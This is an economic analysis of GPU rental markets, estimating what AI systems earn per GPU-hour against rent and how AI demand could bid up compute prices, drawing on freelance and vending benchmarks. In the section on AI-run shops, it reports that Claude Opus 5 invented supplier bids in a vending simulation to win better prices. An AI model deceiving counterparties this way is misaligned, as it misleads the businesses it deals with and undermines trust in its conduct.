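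A miner can therefore gain a lot by switching, but it has to spend heavily first and needs a tenant for two years or more. To recover the whole cost from a 90-day lease, it would have to charge more than $18 per GPU-hour. It could sell the GPUs afterwards, and Margulies says used H100s still fetch 60% of their original price, though he expects this to fall as newer chips arrive. He runs a company that helps buyers finance GPUs, so he benefits when such projects go ahead, but he also warns that a fall in rents could leave their owners without a profit.

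### When the higher bid isn't worth taking

An AI's owner may offer the highest rent and leave as soon as cheaper computing power becomes available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) adds up the payments over three years, but either side could leave on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could count on only about $3.7 billion at any time. After the two companies enlarged the deal, Anthropic's payments were due to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026. Anthropic can give 90 days' notice once the initial fixed periods end in January and March 2027, according to Business Today.

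SpaceX got 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue from a single tenant, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Sridhar Tayur, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, warned in an interview with Quiroz-Gutierrez that the tenants might leave if they find cheaper capacity. They would probably do so when rents were falling, and SpaceX would then have trouble replacing them at the old price.

Suppose in the one-year example the AI's owner leaves after six months, and the operator can then rent out 90% of the hours at only $2.00 each. Its income averages about $3.04 an hour over the year. After the cost of switching, the operator would have done equally well by keeping the original tenant, if that tenant had a contract to pay $3.00 an hour all year. An operator can protect itself by demanding a longer commitment or payment in advance, or by finding more tenants, as SpaceX has done with Google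 and the AI developer Reflection AI.

The AI's owner may also compete with the operator. If the owner uses the rented machines to take customers from the operator's own AI products, the rent has to make up for those losses too. This matters less to an operator like SpaceX, whose AI earns relatively little revenue, than to one whose AI is already successful. It hardly matters to a neocloud with no AI products.

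Some machines are unsuitable for the work. An AI might need faster links between chips than a cluster has, or need to answer customers in London quickly when the cluster is in Iowa. Unsuitable machines reduce V, and therefore what the AI's owner can offer. But machines that suit one AI company badly may suit another well, as Colossus 1 shows, so operators can gain by exchanging them even if both companies do the same kind of work.

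Existing customers with contracts are a more serious obstacle. A large cloud company that broke its promises to them would frighten its other customers, and some customers pay for much more than GPUs. If a bank also buys storage and software that earn the operator $1.50 of profit per GPU-hour it uses, and would take all its business elsewhere if it lost its GPUs, the AI's bid of $4.50 is no longer high enough, even on a one-year lease.

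The operator could instead pay a tenant to leave early. Suppose the tenant has a year left at $3.00 an hour and would have to pay $4.50 for an equivalent machine elsewhere. The tenant uses the machine 90% of the time, so full compensation would be $1.35 per hour of the lease. Other switching costs add 34 cents, so the operator would lose about 12 cents an hour by accepting the AI's bid. The AI's owner might as well rent the other machine and leave the tenant where it is.

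A tenant whose work is worth only $3.50 per GPU-hour is cheaper to buy out. It wouldn't rent another machine at $4.50, so by leaving it loses only the 50 cents it makes on each hour it uses. Compensation costs 45 cents per hour of the lease, and the operator gains 78 cents an hour by switching to AI.

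## What an AI earns from an hour of computing

How much an AI's owner can offer for a machine depends on V, the AI's earnings per GPU-hour after all costs except rent:

V = w × (a × p − c)

where w is the number of jobs the AI finishes per GPU-hour, a is the share of those jobs that customers accept, p is the price of an accepted job, and c is the cost per job of finding customers, checking the work and paying for tools. The AI pays its way only if V is greater than the rent, P.

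Suppose an AI translates product manuals. Each takes two GPU-hours, so w is 0.5 manuals per GPU-hour. Customers accept 80% of the translations and pay $20 for each one they accept. Costs other than computing come to $4 per manual. V is then 0.5 × (0.8 × $20 − $4), or $6 per GPU-hour. If customers accepted only 40%, V would be $2, and the owner would lose money at a rent of $3 per GPU-hour. Halving the acceptance rate cuts V by two-thirds because the owner still pays to find a customer and check the work when the customer rejects it.

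Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give a similar break-even condition for an AI agent that pays its own bills. Over a day or a week, its expected revenue must at least equal what it spends on running the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. They point out that no comprehensive benchmark measures both revenue and operating cost, so an agent can score well on a test even if it completes tasks at a loss. Most estimates of V must therefore combine figures from different sources.

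The most capable model doesn't always have the highest V. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* lists how many of 30 programming tasks each model solves and what a full run costs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 40% of the tasks at about $1,575 a run, or $131 per solved task. GPT 6.1 Sol solved 29% at about $100 a run, or $11 per solved task. If customers paid $50 for each solution, GPT 6.1 Sol would make a profit and Claude Sonnet 5.5 would lose money. The run costs reflect the prices users pay, so they're only a rough guide to the GPU-hours used.

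Customers may also pay far more for work that only the better model can do. A commenter on an essay by Dwarkesh suggested that ten copies of a small model might make better use of the hardware than one copy of a large one. Another replied that even a thousand copies of the small model would fail at many tasks.

### A software engineer on one H100

The essay, published in July 2026, contains the best-known estimate of how high V could go. Dwarkesh argued that if an H100 could run a human-level software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year at current salaries, 15 times the spot price. A year has 8,760 hours, so $250,000 comes to about $28.50 per GPU-hour, and the spot price he used must be about $1.90. Many tenants pay more, and the ratio of V to P falls to about 9.5 at a rent of $3.00 and about 6.3 at $4.50.

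He wasn't describing an existing model. In a later interview he said he thought AI was still far from doing a white-collar worker's whole job.

The estimate is low in one respect. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so $250,000 is about $125 per working hour. An H100 running an AI that did one engineer's work at human speed, day and night, would do more than four years' work in a year. At the same hourly rate, that work would be worth about $1.1 million, provided there was enough of it to fill the extra hours.

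Whether an H100 could do one engineer's work depends on how much computing that work takes. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates this from tests in which people and AI models attempted the same software tasks. On tasks the models could solve, about $80 spent on a model at its developer's listed prices replaced about 13 hours of human work, or roughly $6 an hour. Milkweed takes this to be half the hourly price of an H100 on AWS, and concludes that an hour of expert work needs about half an H100-hour. One H100 could then do the work of two experts at a time.

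That conclusion relies on an H100 costing about $12 an hour, far more than the $2.64 BCG gives as the going rate in April 2026. At $2.64, the $6 would pay for 2.3 H100-hours. But the developer keeps part of the $6 as profit. If its margin were 40%, Dwarkesh's figure for Anthropic in 2025, the computing would cost $3.60 and an hour of expert work would take about 1.4 H100-hours.

Even at 2.3 H100-hours per hour of work, a chip running all year could do nearly two years of one person's work. The assumption of one engineer per H100 therefore looks reasonable for tasks that models can already do. It is much less certain for the rest of an engineer's job, because a model good enough to do it might be larger or need more time on each problem. Milkweed's figures also leave out computing used on tasks that the model fails to solve.

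### What an employer would pay for the engineer

Another reader of the essay objected that Dwarkesh had confused value with price. The engineer's work is worth $250,000 to an employer, but the employer has little reason to replace a person with an AI unless the AI costs less. If several companies offered such an AI, the price would fall further.

The salary might not last either. One commenter attributed its level to the cost of living in the United States, limits on immigration and labour laws, none of which apply to a chip. Another thought an AI engineer might bring in $250,000 a year at first but only $50,000 once coding agents had taken over the work.

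Suppose an employer pays half the human salary, and the AI's owner spends $30,000 a year on sales, tools and people to review the code. The ratio of V to P is then much lower than 15:

| What the AI brings in per year | V | V/P at $1.90 | V/P at $3.00 | V/P at $4.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 (full salary) | $28.54 | 15.0 | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| $125,000 (half salary) | $14.27 | 7.5 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
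| $95,000 (half salary, less other costs) | $10.84 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| $50,000 (the commenter's later figure) | $5.71 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The AI still earns enough to cover its rent in every case. But an owner who makes $1.30 for each dollar of rent can't easily outbid other renters or pay for rapid growth.

Some evidence suggests that customers keep most of the value. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an episode of Dwarkesh's podcast, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel gives Jane Street, a trading firm that sponsors the podcast, as one example. He thinks Jane Street makes far more money from using Anthropic's models than Anthropic makes in profit from selling them to the firm. That money helps Anthropic rent more machines only if Jane Street passes some of it on.

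### What AI laboratories earn

The companies that sell access to leading models provide the best evidence that V can exceed P today. Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh that a megawatt of computing usually costs a laboratory $10 million to $15 million a year, and that Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. At Colossus 1's 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, a megawatt supplies about 6.3 million GPU-hours a year. Anthropic would therefore earn about $8 per GPU-hour from machines that cost it between $1.60 and $2.40. Newer chips use more power and do more work, so they would earn and cost more per hour.

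This is recent. Dylan Patel says OpenAI lost money on each answer when it ran GPT-4 on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. Dwarkesh thinks Anthropic's margin rose from 40% in 2025 to probably more than 80% in 2026 on its Fable model. Each dollar spent on running the model brings in $1.67 at a 40% margin and $5 at 80%. The $5 figure agrees with the top of Patel's range, though the two men talk regularly and may be relying on the same information.

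The $50 million applies only to machines that serve customers. Dylan Patel says the laboratories use about 40% of their computing power this way and the rest for research and development. Spread over all its machines, Anthropic's revenue would be about $20 million per megawatt, or between 1.3 and 2 times what the machines cost. Salaries and other expenses also come out of that revenue, so the ratio of V to P would be lower still.

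Dividing Anthropic's total revenue by its total computing power gives another check on the figure. Dwarkesh expects Anthropic's revenue to reach about $100 billion to $150 billion a year by the end of 2026, when Dylan Patel expects it to have more than 5 gigawatts. That would be at most $20 million to $30 million per megawatt, which is close to the estimate for the whole fleet. Both men are outsiders estimating the company's finances. Elsewhere in the interview, Dylan Patel uses figures from $30 million to more than $60 million per megawatt for revenue from serving customers.

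A laboratory could raise its income by moving machines from research to serving customers, if it had enough customers. Dylan Patel instead expects laboratories to devote more of their machines to research, because a better model would earn them more later. A laboratory might therefore pay a high rent for machines that bring in nothing this year, so its current V doesn't set a strict upper limit on its bids. But it would need investors or other income to cover the rent.

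He also thinks revenue per megawatt could stop rising if safety concerns or regulation keep laboratories from releasing their best models. Customers won't pay extra for a model they can't use, and older models face more competition.

Less prominent companies can cover their rent too. Dylan Patel says it is fairly easy to rent a rack of GB300s, download the open weights of a Kimi model and sell access for more than the rent. If he's right, many tenants have a V above today's rent. The owner of a more capable AI would have to bid more than the most these tenants could afford, which may be well above what they pay now.

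### Agents that sell finished work

A laboratory usually charges for tokens whether or not the customer can use the answer. If a customer spends $10 generating a report that turns out to be unusable, the laboratory keeps the $10, whereas an AI agent that sells finished reports would get nothing for it. The laboratory's customers also find the work, explain it to the model and check the result at their own expense. A laboratory can therefore be very profitable even if an agent using the same model to look for jobs would go broke.

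*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured how well agents complete paid freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations, games and data analysis. Each of the 240 projects included the client's brief, the files and a professional's finished work. Three people decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. The professionals had charged $632.60 per project on average, but half the projects cost $200 or less.

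When Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. It would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991 available, or 1.2%, because its successes were mostly on cheaper projects. That averages about $7 per attempted project, while RLI gives the spending limit as $30 per project. Many of the agents' failures were basic, such as corrupt files and a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

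Newer models do much better. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give 16.1%, but the difference is too small to matter here. Multiplying the success rates by the average project price gives a rough idea of what the newer models would earn:

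| Model | Success rate | Earnings per attempted project | Spending limit per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | $7 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | about $40 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | about $53 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | about $100 | $150 |

If these models spent up to the limit on every project, they would earn little more than they spent, and Fable 5 would lose about $50 per project. In practice they spend less than the limit on most projects. But if the newer models also succeed mainly on cheaper projects, they would earn less than the figures in the table.

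If more than 80% of the listed price of Fable 5 is Anthropic's margin, an agent that spends $150 at that price gets less than $30 of computing. Anthropic could therefore make money on projects that would lose money for an independent agent. At a rent of $3.00 per GPU-hour, $30 pays for 10 GPU-hours, so earnings of $100 per project would be about $10 per GPU-hour before the costs of checking the work and finding clients.

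Mazeika and colleagues report that checking a project took 11.4 minutes on average. At a success rate of 15.8%, someone would have to check more than six projects to find one that a client would accept, which would take about 72 minutes. At the professionals' average pay of about $22 an hour, that adds $26 to the cost of each accepted project, which is affordable for a $600 project but not for a $20 one. The agent would also have to turn down or refund the clients whose projects failed, and they might not come back.

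AI can't yet do this checking reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that estimated GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, nearly three times the rate human evaluators found. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was meant to show was crude and unfinished. A judge that looked only at the picture could easily miss that.

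An agent could earn more by choosing its work carefully. The best results at launch included sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts. If customers accept 60% of an agent's logos at $200 each, it earns $120 per attempt on average, which easily covers $50 of spending. Longer projects might pay even better, since the Center for AI Safety finds that success rates don't fall on projects that take humans longer. Current models can finish some coding and digital art jobs in minutes that would take a person hours, so those jobs could earn a lot per GPU-hour.

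The index is still an incomplete test of earning power. It leaves out projects that involve teamwork or conversations with clients, and the agent doesn't have to find work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to track practical usefulness. But they don't think high scores would mean that AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

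### AI-run shops

Running a business tests some of the skills that the Remote Labor Index leaves out. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has built a simulation in which an AI runs a vending machine business for a year. The AI buys stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and deals with failed deliveries and refund requests, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would reach about $63,000.

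Claude Opus 5 set a record average of $11,182 in a vending test in July 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). It started with $500, according to TechFeed's Japanese summary, so its profit was about $10,700, less than a fifth of what Andon Labs thinks a skilled person could make.

It also invented bids from suppliers to get better prices. A real supplier might find out and stop doing business with it. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8, an earlier model, made less money than its predecessors, and that Andon Labs found no cases of it using their deceptive tactics. The models may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that honesty lowered its profits. But the comparison is a reason not to treat the simulated balances as forecasts of what an AI could legally earn.

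A run takes 60 million to 100 million tokens, which would cost about $250 to $420 at the average price per token in an older test of research agents that Milkweed cites. An AI that could repeat the simulated result in real life would therefore earn a great deal for each GPU-hour it used. Renting one H100 for a year at $3.00 an hour costs about $26,000, enough to pay for the tokens of 60 to 100 vending machines. A million H100s could therefore manage tens of millions of machines, but each machine would need a location, customers and people to restock it.

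Real shops run by AI have done worse than the simulation. Anthropic and Andon Labs have let AI run small shops in a series of experiments called Project Vend. In one, described by Futurism, an agent ran a vending kiosk in a newspaper's offices while another acted as chief executive. The agents started with $1,000 and ran out of money after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

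Andon Labs later opened a shop in San Francisco where an agent named Luna chooses the products and sets the prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Co-founder Axel Backlund says in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* (Pena, 2026) that Luna is making a profit. But *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* reports revenue of only $2,000 to date and quotes Backlund as saying that Luna may lack something strategic it needs to turn a profit. The shop is in an expensive neighbourhood and has human employees, so $2,000 is unlikely to have covered its rent and wages.

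An AI running a café in Stockholm made expensive mistakes when ordering stock. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the AI ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for its fresh sandwiches. Computing is a small part of the cost of a business like this, so cheaper GPU-hours would make little difference to its profits, but a better model could raise them by avoiding bad purchases.

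These experiments are small, and some used models that are now outdated. There is still much less evidence that an agent can earn enough to rent the computing power it runs on than that a laboratory can profit by selling access to the agent's model.

### What the next machine earns

V also depends on how many machines the AI already has. Its owner will put the first copies on the best-paid work, leaving lower-paid work for later copies. Adding another machine can therefore lose money even when average earnings per machine are high.

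Suppose an AI brings in $20 per GPU-hour on its first 1,000 GPUs, $8 on the next 9,000 and $4 on the next 90,000, and each GPU rents for $4.50 an hour. With 10,000 GPUs, the owner earns an average of $9.20 per GPU-hour and makes $47,000 an hour after rent. With 100,000 GPUs, the average is $4.52, which is still above the rent, but the profit falls to $2,000 an hour. The owner would do better to stop at 10,000. Additional GPUs could also reduce Anthropic's profit, even if its average revenue is several times its costs.

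Freelance rates give some idea of how far V might fall. The professionals in the Remote Labor Index earned about $22 an hour, compared with about $125 for the software engineer in Dwarkesh's estimate. An H100 that took a year to do what a freelancer does in 2,000 hours would bring in about $44,000, or $5.00 per GPU-hour, before any discount for the client or the cost of checking the work. If an AI ran out of engineering work and moved on to such projects while paying $4.50 per GPU-hour in rent, it would have at most about $0.50 per GPU-hour left.

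Dwarkesh doubts that each software engineer's work would become less valuable if AI added the equivalent of 10 million more. He compares the argument that it would to the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. Economists generally think that skilled immigration doesn't lower wages in the long run, because people specialise and find new things to do. Dwarkesh admits that AI might increase the supply of labour too much and too quickly for this to hold.

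Readers of Dwarkesh's essay thought the comparison with immigration was weak. Immigrants take years to arrive and learn new specialities, whereas a company could start a million copies of an AI as soon as it had the hardware. Immigrants also spend their wages on things that other people make, while an AI's earnings go to its owners, who may spend or invest them.

The amount of work can also grow while its price falls. If engineers became much cheaper, companies would commission software they couldn't afford before, but they would pay less for each hour of work. Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh that a million new software engineers would lower the cost of hiring one. And if wages took ten years to recover, that wouldn't help an AI's owner who needs to pay higher rents next month.

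The fall in V would be smaller if the AI could do many kinds of work. Milkweed calculates that all the Nvidia chips installed at the end of 2024, about 4 million H100-equivalents, could have done 8 million hours of expert work every hour. He compares this with about a billion knowledge workers and gets a little under 1%. But people work only about a quarter of the hours in a year, so the chips would have matched about 35 million full-time workers, or 3.5%. That is a modest addition to the world's knowledge work but an enormous one to software engineering alone. Milkweed adds that the same chips could soon supply far more labour if the cost of running a model of a given ability kept falling at least tenfold each year.

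Some work also depends on steps that AI can't speed up much. One of Dwarkesh's readers gave the example of designing drugs. An AI might design a drug in a day, but doctors still have to test it on patients, which can take years. The AI's chips could be used to design other drugs in the meantime. But if hospitals can test only 50 new drugs a year, a drug company won't pay much for the AI's five-thousandth design.

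Software customers can be slow too. If an AI rewrites a bank's payment system in a week and the bank takes six months to test it, the AI can spend those months working for other banks. Once every bank has a new system waiting for approval, the AI has to find other work, probably at a lower price.

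## How rents respond when AI systems bid for more

When an AI's owner rents more machines, fewer are left for other tenants. Tenants who lose their machines look for replacements, which raises the rent for everyone, including the AI's owner. Whether the gap between V and P lasts therefore depends on how much the other tenants will pay before they give up, and on how many companies have an AI that can match the owner's bids.

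### Price elasticity

Price elasticity measures how strongly buyers or sellers react to a change in price. If tenants rent 1% fewer GPU-hours when the rent rises by 1%, their demand has an elasticity of −1, or 1 if we leave out the minus sign. At an elasticity of 0.5, they cut back by only 0.5%. A film studio that can put off its rendering until next month probably has a high elasticity, and a bank that needs a fraud detector running all day has a low one.

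Suppose the number of machines is fixed and the other tenants' demand has the same elasticity, e, at every rent. If the rent rises from P₀ to P, they want (P/P₀)^(−e) times as many GPU-hours as before. An AI's owner that takes a share s of the machines leaves them only 1 − s, so the rent has to rise until

P/P₀ = (1 − s)^(−1/e)

| Share taken by the AI | Rent multiplied by, if e = 0.5 | If e = 1 | If e = 2 |
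|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.23 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 75% | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 3.16 |

An AI could rent the first tenth of the world's machines cheaply at any of these elasticities, but the elasticity matters a great deal for larger shares. If rents started at $3 per GPU-hour, an AI that took 90% of the machines would pay $30 per GPU-hour at an elasticity of 1 and $300 at an elasticity of 0.5.

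### Where the buying stops

Suppose V is 15 times the starting rent, as in Dwarkesh's estimate for a software engineer on one H100, and e is 1. If thousands of small customers each run a copy of the AI, none of them noticeably affects the rent, so they keep renting more machines as long as V exceeds P. They stop when 1/(1 − s) reaches 15, at which point they together have 93% of the machines and make no profit because the rent equals V.

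A single large buyer stops sooner, because each machine it adds raises the rent on those it already has. Imagine a world with 1,000 GPUs and a starting rent of $3. With 500 of them, the buyer pays $6 each, or $3,000 an hour. With 600, it pays $7.50 each, or $4,500 an hour. The extra 100 GPUs have really cost it $15 each, twice the going rent. Its profit, s × (V − P), is highest when

1 − s = √(P₀/V)

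which gives a share of 74% and a rent 3.9 times the starting one. The remaining quarter of the machines goes to tenants who pay about a quarter of what the AI could earn on them.

The AI's share is much smaller if V starts closer to the rent. The lower ratios in this table are among those that the software engineer's V gave after discounts for employers, other costs and higher rents:

| V as a multiple of the starting rent | Small buyers, e = 1 | One large buyer, e = 1 | Small buyers, e = 0.5 | One large buyer, e = 0.5 |
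|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 93% | 74% | 74% | 53% |
| 4.8 | 79% | 54% | 54% | 35% |
| 2.4 | 58% | 35% | 35% | 21% |
| 1.3 | 23% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

An AI that earns 15 times its rent could end up running on most of the world's computers even if competing users were reluctant to give them up, while one that earns 1.3 times its rent could not.

A large buyer makes 37% more profit than it would with a single price for everyone if it negotiates every lease privately and pays each operator just enough to displace the present tenant. It then has no reason to stop before 93%, and it pays on average 2.9 times the starting rent (ln 15 divided by 14/15). Large deals are private, but operators talk to one another and read the same press reports, so the last few would probably hold out for much more.

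### What the formula leaves out

Most machines aren't on the market on any given day. If four-fifths are under contract, an AI that takes 10% of the total takes half of what is on offer. With a demand elasticity of 1, the rent doubles, whereas it would rise by only 11% if every machine were available. Spot rents can therefore jump long before an AI has much of the world's hardware, while tenants with contracts pay the same rent until they renew.

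The formula also treats V as fixed, but the price of the AI's work may fall as it sells more. If customers' price elasticity is 1, doubling the amount of work sold halves its price, so the owner's revenue doesn't grow. Take an AI that already uses 5% of the world's machines and brings in 15 times the original rent. Small buyers would stop at 43% of the machines if customers' elasticity is 1 and at 74% if it is 2, compared with 93% if V is fixed. A single owner facing an elasticity of 1 would have no reason to go beyond 5% unless the AI learned to do a new kind of work.

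Constant elasticity is also a simplification. Some tenants, such as an army or a rival laboratory training its next model, might hardly cut their use even if rents rose tenfold, in which case the last few per cent of computing power would cost the AI far more than the formula gives. But higher rents also encourage companies to build more data centres, which limits the rise over the years it takes to build them.

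### How customers react to prices

The closest published estimates of e are for tokens, which customers buy from AI companies, rather than for GPU-hours. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. Many companies host the same open-weight model there at different prices, which allows comparisons between identical products. A simple comparison gave an elasticity of 0.55, which is probably too low because better models tend to be more expensive and more popular. Comparing only providers of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08, and allowing for lasting differences between providers and daily changes in each model's popularity gave 1.11.

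These figures measure how readily customers switch between sellers of the same model. An AI that bids up rents raises costs for all the sellers, so switching doesn't help, and customers have to use less AI or pay more. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the elasticity for the whole market to be substantially smaller. OpenRouter also chooses providers automatically for many customers, partly by price, so some of the measured sensitivity to price comes from its software rather than from customers' decisions.

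In a student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) grouped models by company and price tier and found an average elasticity of 0.78. The result depends on a guess about how much of the market OpenRouter misses, and a different guess raises it to 1.10. Lisk also found that customers rarely switch between open-weight and closed models. When the price of one group of closed models rises by 10%, use of another closed group rises by about 1.3%, but use of an open-weight group rises by less than 0.1%.

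Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models kept about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter despite costing six times as much as open models on average. Tunguz (2025) quotes OpenRouter's conclusion that closed models keep their pricing power for the most important work while cost-conscious users go to open ones. YipitData reports that in 2026 independent developers are moving quickly to cheap models while large companies are staying with the best ones. OpenRouter's customers are therefore probably more sensitive to price than the typical buyer of AI.

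Demand for one seller's product can respond to price very differently from demand across the whole market, as a large discount in the summer of 2026 shows. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of OpenAI's Luna model rose 13.8-fold during a promotion from late July to mid-August. If the discount was the 80% cut that OpenAI made to Luna's price around that time, the price elasticity of demand for Luna was about 1.6. But most of the share that OpenAI gained came from other laboratories, whose machines were presumably used less as a result.

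All these estimates cover weeks or months. Over several years, companies can redesign their products around cheap AI or learn to do without expensive AI, so Demirer and colleagues think demand may respond much more strongly to price in the long run. If e were 0.5 in the first months and 1.5 after a few years, an AI that took half of all machines would at first quadruple the rent, but the rent would later fall to about 59% above its original level. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) predicts that demand will instead become less responsive as AI moves into medical diagnosis, robots and self-driving cars, whose operators can't easily switch AI off when it becomes expensive. The paper bases this prediction on an analogy with electricity and doesn't estimate the effect.

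### From tokens to GPU-hours

Demand for GPU-hours is less elastic than demand for tokens, because rent is only part of what customers pay for tokens. Suppose rent accounts for 40 cents of each dollar spent on tokens, and the elasticity of demand for tokens is 1. To halve token use, the price of tokens has to double. If everything except rent stays the same, the 40 cents must become $1.40, so rent has to rise 3.5-fold. For a laboratory with an 80% margin, rent is 20 cents of each dollar and has to rise sixfold. If the laboratory instead accepted a smaller margin and kept its prices the same, its customers would use as many tokens as before, and no GPUs would be freed.

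An AI's owner would first outbid companies with thin margins for GPUs. A company that hosts open-weight models and earns $3.50 per GPU-hour has to leave the market soon after the rent passes that level, because if it raised its prices, its customers could buy the same model from twenty other hosts. Outbidding a leading laboratory would be much more expensive. The rent might therefore rise slowly while thousands of small hosts drop out, then steeply once only laboratories are left.

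### When rivals have equally good AIs

If two companies have the same AI, neither can keep a gap between V and P for long. The AI that checks insurance claims earns $30 an hour, rents four GPUs at $3 an hour each and has $6 an hour in other expenses. If there are more claims than machines to check them, each company gains by outbidding the other for GPUs until the rent reaches $6, and the whole profit goes to the GPU operators. If there are plenty of machines but few claims, the companies undercut each other until an hour of checking costs $18, and the insurers get the savings. If both machines and claims are somewhat scarce, the rent might settle at $4 and the price at $22. The two companies would still make no profit beyond the ordinary return on running a business.

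Only the first of these outcomes requires high rents. If AI's customers are getting the benefit, rents can stay flat, and an observer might wrongly conclude that AI is earning little.

Token prices show how strong competition for customers already is. Demirer and colleagues calculate that the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 became about a thousand times cheaper within two years. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September 2026 that the company had cut the price of Luna by 80% since its launch, to below the price of some Chinese open-weight models (Fortune 2026). Greater efficiency can account for part of such a cut. OpenAI credits its larger model, Sol, with finding ways to make better use of its GPUs (Willison 2026). If each GPU produced five times as many tokens after the 80% cut, it would bring in as much money as before, and customers would get the whole benefit of the efficiency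 gain.

V therefore falls for a company that stops improving its model, even if it loses no customers. The average price paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues, but this was because customers kept moving to better models. The leading model on OpenRouter usually held first place for only a few months, and none of the ten most popular models of December 2025 had existed in February.

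### The cost of computing as a cap on pay

Economists have worked out what happens if this competition runs its full course. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI can do every kind of valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Let α be the amount of computing needed to do one hour of a person's work. Nobody will pay a person more for that hour than the computing would cost, so in the long run

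pay per hour ≤ price of computing × α

with the two sides equal for work that people and AI both do. Some people will still do work that AI could take over, such as hospitality or the arts, but for less than the cap, because otherwise it would be worth automating.

Workers' pay doesn't fall to zero, because a person who does the work frees machines for something else, but it stops rising with the economy. As the number of machines grows without limit, workers' share of national income approaches zero and the share that goes to owners of computing power approaches 100%. Restrepo assumes perfect competition, so developers earn nothing extra for having invented the AI and, in this report's terms, V has fallen to P everywhere.

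The cap also limits how high AI can push the rent. Milkweed's figures suggested that an hour of expert work takes about 1.4 H100-hours, if Anthropic's margin was 40%. At a rent of $3 per H100-hour, the computing for that hour costs $4.20. If bidding raised the rent to $30, the computing would cost $42, nearly twice the $22 an hour that freelancers in the Remote Labor Index earned. AI would be too expensive for that work once the rent passed about $16, even if it did the job perfectly. The AI's owners would have to find better-paid work for additional machines or stop bidding.

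This long-run result is a poor guide to the next few years. Restrepo puts the capacity of all existing computers at 10^21 operations per second and gives 10^15 as the lowest estimate for a human brain. At that rate, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10^24 operations per second, 8,000 times the capacity of the computers. The comparison is crude because nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, and Milkweed estimates that today's chips could do a far larger share of the world's work. But both estimates suggest that computing would remain scarce for years after AI learned to do everything, which would keep rents high. Operators would earn a lot during those years, and so would an AI developer with something its competitors lacked.

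### How an AI's owner keeps a margin

A better model is the most obvious advantage, because rivals can't afford to bid more than their own AI earns. But a model with higher benchmark scores doesn't necessarily earn more. OpenRouter's customers mostly choose models well below the best available, and different models lead in different kinds of work. A developer with a large advantage in programming but none in translation, where customers care mainly about price, could outbid rivals for as many machines as its programming work can fill.

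Old contracts can be just as valuable. 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, a Taiwanese news report from August 2026, reports that customers who fixed their rents in the previous two years now pay less than the spot price. Suppose an AI's owner rents 10,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each until 2028, and competition then raises the market rent to $6, which is also what the AI earns per GPU-hour. The owner makes $40,000 an hour from the old contracts. Renting more GPUs wouldn't add to that profit, since each would earn exactly its rent, but the owner could afford to run new ones at a loss for a while to win customers. When the contracts end, the $4 difference goes to the operators who rent out the GPUs.

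An owner that bought its machines is in the same position for as long as they last. It doesn't pay the higher rent, so it keeps more cash than a competitor with an equally good AI. An economist would still count the $6 it could get from a tenant as a cost, and would attribute most of its profit to the chips. The cash matters more for growth, because lenders and chip suppliers don't care which part of the business it came from.

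These advantages can also become disadvantages. A developer that signs a three-year contract when prices peak, as several did in 2023, has to keep paying the old price while newer competitors pay less.

### When operators can set the rent

A shortage of machines can raise rents even if no operator has market power. An operator has market power only if it can raise the rent by keeping machines off the market or by charging each tenant the most that tenant will pay.

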